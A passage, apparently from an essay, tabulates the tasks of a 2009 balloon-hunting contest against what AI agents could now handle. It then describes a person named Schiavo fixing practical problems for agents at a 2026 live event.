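| Build a website with personal links | The MIT team, in about two days | Agents; once staff gave them accounts, those in the AI Village put 13 small web services online in under 90 minutes |
| Search Twitter and rivals' websites | The iSchools analysts | Agents |
| Compare written reports | MIT team members | Agents, though invented reports are now harder to spot |
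| Judge photographs | MIT team members | Agents, with people checking doubtful cases |
| Telephone businesses near a sighting | Georgia Tech employees | Voice software, or people hired as GroundAssist tried to hire them |
| Trade sightings with rivals | George Hotz | Agents, if the rivals trust them |
| Go and look | Friends and relatives nearby | Someone nearby |

An AI coordinator would save the most time in answering people. The MIT team had to judge a report every two or three minutes, whereas copies of a model could reply to every report at once and ask each sender for more details. Sending someone to a park would take as long as it did in 2009, unless a worker found through a marketplace was closer than a friend would have been.

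Schiavo's work in 2026 was harder to describe in advance than an errand like that. When her printer broke, she went to a print shop, and before the event she tested the microphones and Wi-Fi in the room. When an agent fell silent in front of the guests, she suggested that the other agents improvise. The agents couldn't see the room, so they depended on her to notice what had gone wrong.
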